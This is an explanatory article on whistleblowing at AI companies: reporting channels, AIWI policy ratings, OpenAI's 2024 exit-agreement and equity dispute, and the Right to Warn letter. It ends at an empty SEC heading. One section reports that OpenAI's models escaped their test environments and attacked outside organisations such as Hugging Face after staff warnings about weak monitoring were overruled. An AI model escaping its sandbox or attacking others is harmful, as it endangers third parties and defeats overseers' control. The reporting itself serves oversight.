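# Whistleblowing and worker-led oversight in AI companies

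## What whistleblowing means in an AI company

Whistleblowing is a current or former worker's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger at an organisation to someone who may be able to act on it. Nurses, auditors and engineers have done it for decades. It drew new attention in AI in June 2024, when current and former OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about the technology they were building. A few private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models, and their staff often learn of a fault in a model, or of a promise the company has dropped, before outsiders do. Ben Gantt, a Harvard law student writing for the labour-law site OnLabor, writes that these workers have "unique visibility into the risks".

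*Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) gives the usual academic definition of whistleblowing, which is the "disclosure by organization members (former or current) of illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" to people or bodies that may be able to do something about them. On this account, a whistleblower lacks the authority to stop the practice, so a chief executive who cancels a dangerous launch would not count as one. People whose job is to report problems do count. Near and Miceli mention a Defense Department auditor who said he was moved to another post against his will after he reported overcharging for aircraft parts. Safety researchers at AI companies are in much the same position, because the company pays them to find faults but may still dislike hearing about them.

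Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing excludes employees who merely think a legitimate practice could be better. In AI companies, that boundary is hard to draw because staff and managers often disagree about whether a practice is dangerous. A definition for these companies has to cover danger as well as wrongdoing.

The law protects only some whistleblowing. A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields from punishment because its content, its recipient and the reporter's state of belief all meet the law's requirements. A worker who tells a journalist the truth about a serious danger is a whistleblower in the ordinary sense, but may have no protection if the statute covers only reports to regulators. Retaliation is dismissal, demotion or other harm done to a worker because of a protected disclosure. Bullying is also common, and *Whistleblowing, ethics of* (Boot, 2022) mentions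 even prison. Because the legal definition of retaliation requires a protected disclosure, a company can punish someone for speaking up without meeting it.

Worker-led oversight is broader than whistleblowing and includes any attempt by staff, individually or together, to check what their company builds, how safely, and for whom. In 2018, Google employees pressed the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a contract with the US Defense Department. They objected to the customer and the intended use, and their objection did not depend on exposing a secret.

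### The skipped-test example

The following case is invented. An AI company plans eight weeks of safety testing for a new model. A competitor announces a launch, so managers bring their own date forward and stop the testing after three weeks. No statute clearly forbids this. The model has hurt nobody so far, and nobody knows what the remaining tests would have found. Three people know what happened:

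- A safety researcher on the company's staff designed several of the tests and knows which ones never ran.
- A product engineer, also on staff, works on the launch and saw the schedule change. Safety is no part of the engineer's job.
- An evaluator works for an outside contractor, which the AI company hired to run some of the tests. The evaluator has no employment contract with the AI company itself.

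The story is plausible. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) warns that commercial pressure might lead developers to cut corners on safety, and that outsiders would struggle to notice.

Near and Miceli break a case like this into four decisions. The observer decides whether the conduct is wrong, and then whether to report it. The organisation decides whether to stop the conduct, and whether to punish the person who reported it. The three witnesses already differ at the first decision. The researcher can say which risks nobody has measured, while the engineer may know only that a date moved. Managers might answer that the early tests found nothing and that the rest would have repeated them, which could well look true to the engineer.

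Near and Miceli cite a 1981 survey by the US Merit Systems Protection Board. The board sent questionnaires to 12,000 randomly chosen federal employees, and about 65% responded. Some 80% of respondents put the prospect of getting something done among their two most important motives for deciding to report, while about 40% named protection from retaliation. The figures apply only loosely to AI companies, because they are decades old and come from civil servants, who had more job security than a software engineer has. They do suggest that a law against retaliation will not persuade many people to report if they expect their report to change nothing.

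The sections on California, US federal, European Union and British law cover whom the researcher, the engineer and the evaluator may each tell.

### Whom the worker tells

An internal disclosure goes through the company's own channels, such as a manager, a hotline, a compliance officer or a board committee. An official disclosure goes to a public body with some power over the company, such as a regulator or a prosecutor. A public disclosure goes to a journalist or is posted online.

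Scholars dispute whether an internal report counts as whistleblowing, and some use the word only for people who report outside the organisation. Ethical Systems' *Internal Reporting*, a guide from a business-ethics research group, prefers "internal reporting" for complaints made within the firm, and notes that the great majority of employees begin there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* lists the usual elements of whistleblowing as an insider, non-public information, illegal or immoral activity, a route around the normal chain of command, and the intention to solve the problem. By that test, a safety researcher blows the whistle by writing to the board but not by complaining to a line manager. Near and Miceli count both internal and external reports, because in either case the organisation learns that somebody knows about the practice and means to stop it.

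The wide sense of whistleblowing, which includes internal reports, is more useful for AI companies. A statute may protect an email to a compliance officer but not the same email to a journalist, and a definition that covered only the second would hide this difference. Internal and external reports are also connected. According to Ethical Systems, when organisations punish or discourage internal reports, bad practices typically get worse until someone feels obliged to go to the press or a government agency.

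### Leakers, objectors and petitioners

A leaker passes confidential information out of an organisation without permission, for any reason. If the product engineer sends the launch schedule to a technology blog because its readers want the date, that is only a leak, but sending it to show that the company dropped five weeks of testing is also whistleblowing. A whistleblower who uses only internal channels does not leak anything. Anonymity does not determine whether someone is a whistleblower. Near and Miceli treat Deep Throat, the secret source in the Watergate scandal, as one.

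A conscientious objector refuses to take part in something they believe is wrong, as when a safety researcher declines to sign off a model and says no more about it. The refusal keeps the researcher from taking part, but it may not alert anyone who could correct the problem. The same encyclopedia's entry on *Civil Disobedience* also distinguishes conscientious objection from civil disobedience, in which people aim to communicate their condemnation and their wish for a change in law or policy.

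The philosopher Michael Davis holds that the point of whistleblowing is to avoid complicity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On his account, employees must speak out when their firm is doing something seriously wrong and their own work will contribute to it unless the facts become public. This explains why the researcher, whose test results help to justify the launch, might feel more bound to speak than the engineer does. But the account is too narrow for a study of AI companies because it covers only current insiders. It would exclude Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, and the former employees who have criticised OpenAI since leaving.

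A petitioner openly asks for a change of course, usually with colleagues, and needs no secret information. Two hundred employees who sign a letter asking management to finish the tests are petitioning. If they publish the letter and it reveals to the public that the tests stopped early, they are also whistleblowing. Labour law and whistleblower law protect different things, so whether the signatories have any protection can depend on which description fits.

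### What sets AI companies apart

A few private firms hold most of the evidence about AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "information asymmetries" between developers and everyone else. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose during development, and how their models did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. Some of this secrecy is justified, for example to protect intellectual property or keep a model secure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, found "systemic opacity" in the industry, and listed pre-release testing among the areas where the public knows too little. It recommended whistleblower protection as one way to reveal information that developers choose not to publish.

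The gap is widest for models that a company uses internally but has not released, since outside researchers can at least probe a public chatbot. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes a set of facts that companies could publish about such models, but concedes that developers might disclose nothing beyond that list. For now, much of what the public hears comes through reporters. The Axios story *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. One researcher, also quoted in Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026), expected models smarter than people to "be able to trick us successfully". It is informative that so many insiders share this fear, but their accounts are still testimony that ordinary readers could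 not check against the models.

Many of the feared harms also break no law. Unlike an accountant who finds false invoices, the safety researcher in the invented case can't point to a statute, only to a risk that nobody measured. Gantt observes that existing whistleblower protections generally cover only reports of law-breaking, and gives the example of an employee who had disclosed early on that some models foster emotional attachment in users and contribute to psychotic episodes. In *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg add the examples of biased hiring software and damage to children's mental health. Both work for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, so they have an interest in wider protection, but their examples are sound regardless. California has since extended protection to some warnings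 of catastrophic danger, and a federal bill would go further.

In almost all of the United States, an employer may dismiss a worker at any time without giving a reason, unless a contract or a particular law forbids it. Lawyers call this employment at will. A worker dismissed for reporting a serious risk might sue for wrongful termination in violation of public policy, as Gantt notes, but only after losing the job. Each American whistleblower statute makes an exception to at-will employment, and the general rule still applies to workers outside that exception.

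Being paid in shares gives AI company employees more to lose by speaking up. Shares or similar rights make up a large part of their pay, and employees earn them over several years and often cannot sell them freely while the company remains private. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, had equity worth about $1.7 million, which OpenAI at first made conditional on a promise not to criticise the company. Shares also give employees a financial interest in a launch going ahead. In the skipped-test example, the researcher and the engineer would both probably be richer if the model came out on time and nobody asked about the tests.

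AI staff have unusual bargaining power because companies compete for a limited supply of skilled people. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) links that scarcity to the success of earlier staff campaigns. A well-regarded researcher who loses one job can probably find another, but an evaluator employed by a contractor has much less bargaining power.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

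In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman described the main options for people who are unhappy with an organisation. They can leave it (exit) or try to change it by complaining (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that makes people reluctant to leave and so more likely to complain first. Hirschman revised the argument in a follow-up article, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1974). He wrote mainly about customers and members, but Near and Miceli applied the idea to employees and classed whistleblowing as a form of voice.

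Hirschman expected people to choose voice over leaving when the public interest is at stake. If a food company's product starts to taste worse, customers go elsewhere, but if it becomes a health hazard, they protest. Speaking up about a public danger can even feel rewarding in itself. By this reasoning, concerns about AI safety should lead many people to speak up. But Hirschman also saw that people who care a great deal may keep quiet because they expect somebody else to make the effort. In an AI company, the researcher, the engineer and the evaluator could each be waiting for one of the others to speak up.

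Voice also conveys more information than exit. If the researcher resigns without giving reasons, managers learn only that someone left, and the public learns nothing. Hirschman described dissatisfied customers who move between equally bad suppliers, so that each firm replaces the customers it loses and never notices the discontent. Safety staff who move between rival AI companies could have the same effect. Hirschman thought voice was most valuable where producers do not yet know how to do the job well, which fairly describes AI safety testing. An employee can also combine voice and exit by resigning and publicly explaining why, if their contracts allow it.

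Hirschman's 1970 book had treated exit as easy for anyone without loyalty. The article corrected this by recognising that leaving can be expensive for purely economic reasons. Unvested shares make leaving expensive for AI staff, so by Hirschman's logic they should push staff towards voice. But employees, unlike a supermarket's customers, can be dismissed for complaining. An at-will employee who speaks up may be forced out and lose the same shares, so the financially safest course is to stay and say nothing.

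Loyalty does not reliably lead employees to speak up either. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* cites research in which loyalty is one reason insiders don't report misconduct. Philosophers disagree about how much loyalty employees owe. Many business ethicists hold that employees have a real duty of loyalty to the firm, and that whistleblowing needs justification because it breaches that duty; others see only an exchange of labour for money. In Richard DeGeorge's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, employees may blow the whistle when doing so will prevent harm to society, but whether they have a duty to do so also depends on the chance of success and the consequences for them. Those consequences can be severe. Tyler Shultz told a state regulator that the blood-testing company Theranos was deceiving people about its products. He and his family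 faced the company's lawyers, which cost them hundreds of thousands of dollars.

By DeGeorge's standard, the safety researcher has the strongest case for speaking out because they have the best evidence and the best chance of being heard. The evaluator may know almost as much but can do less with that knowledge. The contractor can replace an evaluator who quits, and a complaint made through the contractor goes to a firm that depends on the AI company for its fees.

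## Raising a concern inside the company

In the skipped-test example, the researcher would probably first tell a manager that the missing tests matter. If the manager disagrees, the researcher needs another channel inside the company. OpenAI has published the most detailed account of its internal channels, so its rules are the easiest to follow from start to finish. The first version was three pages long (OpenAI, 2024), and a 13-page Raising Concerns Policy replaced it in January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

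### Following a report through OpenAI

Everyone who works for OpenAI may use the policy, including interns and contractors' staff. Contractors' staff should tell their own employer first, unless the problem is an emergency or involves OpenAI employees. If the company in the example had the same rule, the evaluator could report directly to the company, because the company's own managers cut the tests. Where European Union law requires it, OpenAI also protects former employees, job applicants and several other groups.

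OpenAI sorts reports into misconduct and AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking the law or a company policy, or creating a workplace health and safety risk. An AI safety concern is any good-faith worry that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. OpenAI's examples include gaps in launch processes and in red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). The researcher would be reporting misconduct if managers intentionally broke a written safety policy when they cut the tests, but only a safety concern if the policy left the length of testing to their judgement.

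At OpenAI, a misconduct report can go to a manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, the security investigators or the Integrity Line, a round-the-clock service for anonymous reports. The line dates to April 2024, according to the company's announcement of its new policy (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it gives any credible allegation to an investigation team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. The investigators collect documents, interview the people involved and try to establish whether anyone broke a law or policy. They then take their findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. In serious cases, OpenAI may also notify the board's Audit Committee. The reporter should normally get an update within 30 days. After some cases, including those about retaliation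 or harassment, OpenAI may check on the reporter again 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation.

OpenAI handles safety concerns differently from misconduct. It prefers staff to raise them in ordinary research, product and launch discussions, because judging them takes a lot of context. Anyone who feels uncomfortable doing that, or who thinks an issue needs more attention, can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance then reviews the concern with subject experts to establish whether "the right decision makers" have made the decision with enough information. It may take the matter to senior leadership, the internal Safety Advisory Group, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI does not consider this a formal investigation. The deadlines it lists under misconduct don't cover safety concerns, and it promises only to tell the person who raised the concern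 when the review has ended.

In the case of the skipped test, compliance might find that the managers had the authority to shorten the testing and knew which tests they were dropping. It could then treat the change as a business decision and close the review, even if the researcher was right about the danger.

OpenAI shares reporters' names only with people who need to know them. It also has no access to technical data that might identify someone who uses the Integrity Line anonymously, though Compliance can send that person questions through the line. These precautions work less well when few people know the facts. Even an anonymous account of the tests that never ran, if detailed, would point to the researcher who designed them.

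### What OpenAI added in 2026

The most detailed outside review of the new policy is *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit founded in Berlin that advises insiders at AI companies. AIWI had made 13 recommendations on the 2024 version, and it found that OpenAI had since met eight of them at least in part, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI gave the Compliance team a central role, which reduced company lawyers' role. It also made AI safety a separate category and introduced deadlines for replies.

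The deadlines were new. Late in 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, sent companies a questionnaire about whistleblowing. OpenAI answered that its policy had no specific timelines for acknowledging, updating or resolving reports. It is unclear whether AIWI's recommendations led to the improvement, because OpenAI told the group that it was already revising the policy when they arrived.

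AIWI also listed what was still missing. A reporter who disagrees with the outcome cannot appeal and has no stated way to go directly to the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI does not explain whether staff could enforce its promises in court where no statute applies, and outside the EU it does not promise to ask for consent before sharing a reporter's identity. SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, requires an anonymous channel and monthly updates, but OpenAI does not commit to the updates. AIWI acknowledged that OpenAI might do some of these things without having written them down.

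### The other companies

In December 2025 Anthropic published part of its whistleblowing policy, covering only how to report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The RSP is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. This limit matters because staff can have many concerns that the RSP does not cover. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) gave a first assessment of the published rules.

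On a page updated in July 2026, Anthropic lists three channels for staff to raise safety concerns: an emergency system for incidents that may involve harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible breaches of the RSP. A researcher could therefore report skipped tests anonymously if the RSP required those tests. Otherwise, the general forum seems like the natural place to report them, but Anthropic does not describe it as anonymous.

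Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that its whistleblowing policy was public, and pointed to Google's code of conduct. The Institute did not accept this and lists the company in its index as having no public policy. Meta's code of conduct mentions a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, but the Institute could not find a public copy. xAI keeps its policy private. The only reason it gave, in the Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025), was that the policy applies only to xAI employees.

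The table combines what the companies have published with what they told the Institute in late 2025. It leaves out Microsoft, which neither the Institute's index nor AIWI's ratings cover.

| Company | What is public | What staff can report | Where reports go | Promised replies | Anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy, January 2026 | Breaches of law or company policy; AI safety concerns | Manager, Compliance, HR, Legal or Integrity Line | Misconduct: receipt in 2 business days, update in 30 days. Safety: no deadline | Anonymous line that allows two-way messages |
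| Anthropic | Policy on RSP breaches, December 2025 | RSP breaches under the public policy; by its own account, also law-breaking and wider safety concerns | Emergency system, general forum or anonymous channel | No survey answer | Anonymous channel for RSP breaches |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | By its own account, law-breaking, safety concerns, pressure to drop them, and misleading claims about AI | By its own account, a board member, ethics officer, compliance, legal, HR or an outside party | By its own account, receipt in 7 days, update in 30, outcome in 90 | By its own account, anonymous with technical safeguards |
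| Meta | Code of conduct | No survey answer | Channels in the code, including an integrity line | No survey answer | No survey answer |
| xAI | Short statement on reports to government agencies | By its own account, law-breaking only | By its own account, a manager, legal or HR | None | By its own account, anonymous but with no stated technical safeguards |

Based on these answers, an xAI researcher who saw skipped tests would be in the weakest position, because xAI's policy covers only violations of law and no statute clearly forbids the decision in the example. Google DeepMind's answers are the most generous on almost every point, but they describe internal policies that outsiders cannot read.

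### What the ratings measure

In 2025 AIWI began a campaign called Publish Your Policies, now with more than 35 signatories, to get AI companies to open their whistleblowing systems to outside review. The campaign's open call, AIWI's *AI Companies*, defines three levels of transparency:

- Level 0 is a bare statement that a policy exists, with a contact address and a general promise not to retaliate.
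- Level 1 is the policy itself, including who it protects, how investigations work, how long they take and how to appeal.
- Level 2 is evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, how the company resolved them and how many reporters later left.

AIWI rated OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral. All six reached Level 0, only OpenAI reached Level 1, and none reached Level 2. Anthropic's partial publication has not changed its rating.

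These ratings cover only what a company publishes. AIWI acknowledges that a company could score well with a poor policy, or reach Level 2 by publishing figures that reveal retaliation. A good policy can also fail if managers don't follow it or staff have never heard of it. But publishing a policy lets outsiders find gaps in it, as AIWI did with OpenAI's missing appeals process.

The Future of Life Institute's survey covers the content of whistleblowing policies as well as their publication, but it relies on companies' own answers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all chose the strongest answer on independence, which is that the people who handle reports can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. But AIWI could not tell from OpenAI's new policy how independent the Compliance team was from executives, Legal and HR. Google DeepMind also claimed the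 best deadlines of any company that answered, yet AIWI cites an evaluation of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that placed Google among the bottom three. The evaluation may have covered a different part of Google, but it is a reason to be cautious about self-reported answers.

Level 2 figures would be better evidence, and companies in other industries already produce them. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. AI companies have been less forthcoming. In *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, said that one company, which he would not name, had answered the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not respond to Transformer's questions for the article about publishing their policies.

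### Why companies want to hear first

Companies have good reasons to want concerns raised internally before anyone takes them outside the company. OpenAI argues that this lets it understand problems early and learn from them. A colleague who knows the model may see at once that a worrying result came from a broken test, or that another team has already fixed the fault, while an outsider might need weeks to work that out. Safety decisions also involve honest disagreement, and OpenAI asks staff to consider whether a decision they dislike was made with good intentions, sound reasoning and proper debate.

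Companies also worry that whistleblowers will reveal trade secrets. OpenAI still forbids current and former employees to reveal them, except in disclosures that the law protects, and cites the importance of its technology to US national security. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. That argument is stronger against disclosures to the press than against reports to a regulator, which can keep them confidential. OpenAI's policy allows staff to go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company.

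Many whistleblowing advocates also want internal channels to work. Koch told Transformer that good channels catch risks early and stop small problems from becoming crises. Most people try them first. AIWI cites a 2021 report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission in which three-quarters of the whistleblowers who received awards had initially raised their concerns internally.

The case for reporting internally first is much weaker when the people who receive the report already know about the problem and have chosen to accept it. AIWI advises insiders to consider how likely senior management is to be unaware of the issue, and whether the report fits the company's commercial interests. It also recommends seeing an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern, partly because research on companies sued for retaliation under US federal whistleblower statutes found that the worker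 had reported internally in more than nine out of ten cases. That figure does not prove that internal reporting is riskier, because if nearly everyone starts inside the company, most retaliation cases will involve people who did so.

### Lawyers, fear and silence

A company's legal department has a conflict of interest when it handles reports against the company. Its lawyers owe their duty to their employer, and they may have to defend the managers' decision if the case reaches court. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group that AIWI quotes, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially ones that lawyers run. AIWI is also worried about attorney-client privilege, the rule that keeps a client's conversations with its lawyers confidential. OpenAI has not ruled out using it, so a worker who sues over retaliation might not be able to see what the company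 said about the original report.

Moving the work to Compliance, as OpenAI has done, reduces this problem but does not remove it, because Compliance also answers to the company. According to Longterm Wiki, Microsoft engineer Shane Jones alleged that the company's legal team had blocked his attempts to warn the public about harmful images from its Copilot Designer tool. If the allegation is true, the lawyers were limiting damaging publicity, as companies generally expect them to do.

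Some workers never file a report. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier AI companies and found that many did not know about or understand their employers' whistleblowing systems. One respondent to its anonymous survey wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. At least one former insider told AIWI that managers would automatically learn if someone took the internal whistleblowing training, which would discourage the people who needed it. AIWI campaigns on this issue and its respondents may not be typical, so the answers show that some insiders fear consequences but not how common that fear is.

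A policy also can't easily prevent subtle consequences. OpenAI counts isolating a worker or singling them out as retaliation, but it excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A researcher who gets a poor review after complaining about the tests would have to show that the review was a punishment.

What happens to colleagues can affect whether staff raise concerns more than any written promise does. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in autumn 2026. In an open letter to the company's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that the dismissals and the way OpenAI communicated them had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI denies that it punished them for raising safety concerns and says they mishandled sensitive information, according to WNYC's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*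 (2026). The researchers have an obvious interest in their account. But even if OpenAI is right about why it dismissed them, staff who cannot tell which conduct led to the dismissals may decide to say less.

### The warnings about monitoring at OpenAI

Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman reported in The New York Times on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI executives had overruled two employees who raised a security concern. The reporters saw emails in which the employees told top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no further security measures. The article also ran in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) and in Business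 Standard (2026) under the same headline.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a technical report on the breach. Sabin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that several signs of the models exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments had appeared weeks before the attack, and that the company had missed or failed to act on them.

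OpenAI's fullest reply to the Times appears in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary on the technology site DoNews. Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson, said that OpenAI takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated internal channels for them. Pusateri acknowledged that the company needed to improve its safety work faster and said it had slowed some AI development. At least in this summary, OpenAI does not dispute the emails or explain why executives turned the warning down.

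The emails are strong evidence that the warning reached people with the power to act on it. The claim that nothing changed afterwards has weaker support, because it comes from the two employees, whom the Times did not name. Better monitoring might have revealed the escapes sooner, but it might not have prevented the breach, because Sabin's account suggests that OpenAI failed to act on some of the signs it already had.

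As in the skipped-test example, a release date outweighed a safety concern. The case also exposes a weakness in OpenAI's written procedure. Compliance is supposed to check whether the right people made a decision with enough information. Here, top executives had read the warning and answered it, so a reviewer could reasonably have concluded that the decision met that standard. Employees told the Times that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most day-to-day security decisions. The concern would probably have had to reach the board's Safety and Security Committee for anyone to overrule executives at that level. Under the 2026 policy, Compliance, not the employees who raised the concern, decides whether to send it there.

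## Secrecy agreements and employee shares

A safety researcher who can't get a concern resolved inside the company may consider telling someone outside, or resigning and speaking afterwards. By then the researcher has usually signed contracts that limit both. These contracts can keep a worker quiet without a dismissal or demotion, so there may be no obvious act of retaliation to challenge in court.

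A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids revealing confidential information. In the skipped-test example, it would normally cover the test schedule and the emails about the launch date. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticising the company, even when the criticism is based on public information. If a newspaper had already reported that testing stopped after three weeks, an NDA alone would not prevent a researcher from calling the decision reckless, but a non-disparagement agreement would.

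Some employers also make staff agree in advance to take any dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court, which critics call forced arbitration. Workers can still complain, but Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that companies use it to keep disputes out of view. Colleagues with the same problem may never hear how an earlier case ended.

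A company's control over share sales is less obvious. Staff at a private company generally wait for a tender offer, a sale that the company arranges on its own terms. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have cashed out US$14 billion, according to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). A stock-market listing weakens the company's control because staff can eventually sell to anyone. Anthropic was a public company by November 2026, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026).

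### OpenAI's exit terms

The news site Vox revealed OpenAI's terms to the public on 17 May 2024 in Piper (2024), *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. Five days later, Vox published a second article, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents.

OpenAI gave departing employees a "general release" to sign. A general release is usually a promise not to sue over past events, but OpenAI's also contained nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms. Piper reported that it banned criticism of the company for life and that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it. Employers commonly offer severance pay in return for such promises, but OpenAI offered only the vested equity that employees had already earned.

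The separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign or lose their equity, which OpenAI issued as "units". But in two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to study them, OpenAI insisted on the deadline. When another asked for two more weeks, OpenAI warned that not signing "could impact your equity".

Most departing employees signed. One refused and hired a lawyer, and OpenAI then changed the threat. Its new documents no longer mentioned cancelling his units, but barred him from future tender offers unless he signed. He would still own the units, so OpenAI could truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but he might have no way to sell them.

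The holding company's incorporation documents also allowed OpenAI to cut a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero and gave it complete discretion over who could sell their equity. The power to cut equity also affected employees who had no plans to leave, because anyone who angered managers could lose past earnings along with their job.

### What Kokotajlo put at risk

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and left in April 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly, and he refused to sign the exit agreement. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* puts the equity he risked losing at roughly $2 million, above the $1.7 million estimate.

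In an online discussion started by a user called simeon_c, Kokotajlo said he thought the equity he gave up was at least 85% of his family's net worth. At 85%, if the equity was worth $1.7 million, the family had about $300,000 left. The table uses those figures.

| | If he signed | If he refused |
|---|---|---|
| Vested equity, about $1.7 million | Kept | At risk of cancellation after 60 days |
| Other family wealth, about $300,000 | Kept | Kept |
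| Criticism of OpenAI using public facts | Forbidden for life | Allowed |
| OpenAI's confidential information | Still secret | Still secret |

Kokotajlo had accepted confidentiality terms when he joined OpenAI, and refusing the exit agreement did not cancel them. By refusing, he risked most of his family's money only to keep the right to criticise the company, and he still could not reveal its secrets. He wrote that he was not yet sure what he wanted to say.

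### What OpenAI withdrew

On 18 May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. He said the company had never taken back vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then showed that Altman had signed the incorporation documents in April 2023. His signature proves he approved them, but not that he read every clause. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier.

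On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo therefore kept his equity. OpenAI also removed non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from existing ones, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The exception was mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the leaver.

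The confidentiality duties remained. One former employee noticed that their release email lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement, and asked OpenAI for permission before telling anyone.

OpenAI's assurance about share sales was also weaker than its promise about cancellation. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had always been eligible to sell at the same price as others and that "we don't expect that to change". But in at least two tender offers, former employees could sell only up to $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell up to $10 million.

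Equity was still an issue for departing AI staff in September 2026, when Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon had given up his equity to leave Anthropic. That alone does not show that Anthropic used terms like OpenAI's, because employees can lose equity for other reasons, such as not having fully vested.

### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former AI employees published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, including Kokotajlo, but all four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

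The signatories argued that confidentiality agreements left them free to raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. Companies will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. Companies will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
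3. Companies will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with those bodies or the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Companies will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle was the most controversial. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed, and should not release confidential information unnecessarily. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that the principle would still let safety staff decide for themselves when to reveal secrets. He predicted that product teams would then stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic disagreed, because her colleagues sought her views on launches even though they knew she might delay them. But her example concerns objections raised inside a company,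 and Achiam was mainly worried about leaks.

In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, one of the letter's signatories, separates trade secrets, which could help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. The number of weeks a company spent on testing would usually belong in the second group.

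Companies have adopted the principles unevenly. OpenAI met much of the first when it dropped its non-disparagement terms, although it made no firm promise about access to share sales. OpenAI's Integrity Line and Anthropic's anonymous channel meet part of the second. OpenAI lets employees contact outside authorities, but this falls short of the third principle, which also covers speaking to the public. Its rules on trade secrets fall short of the fourth.

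### The complaint to the SEC

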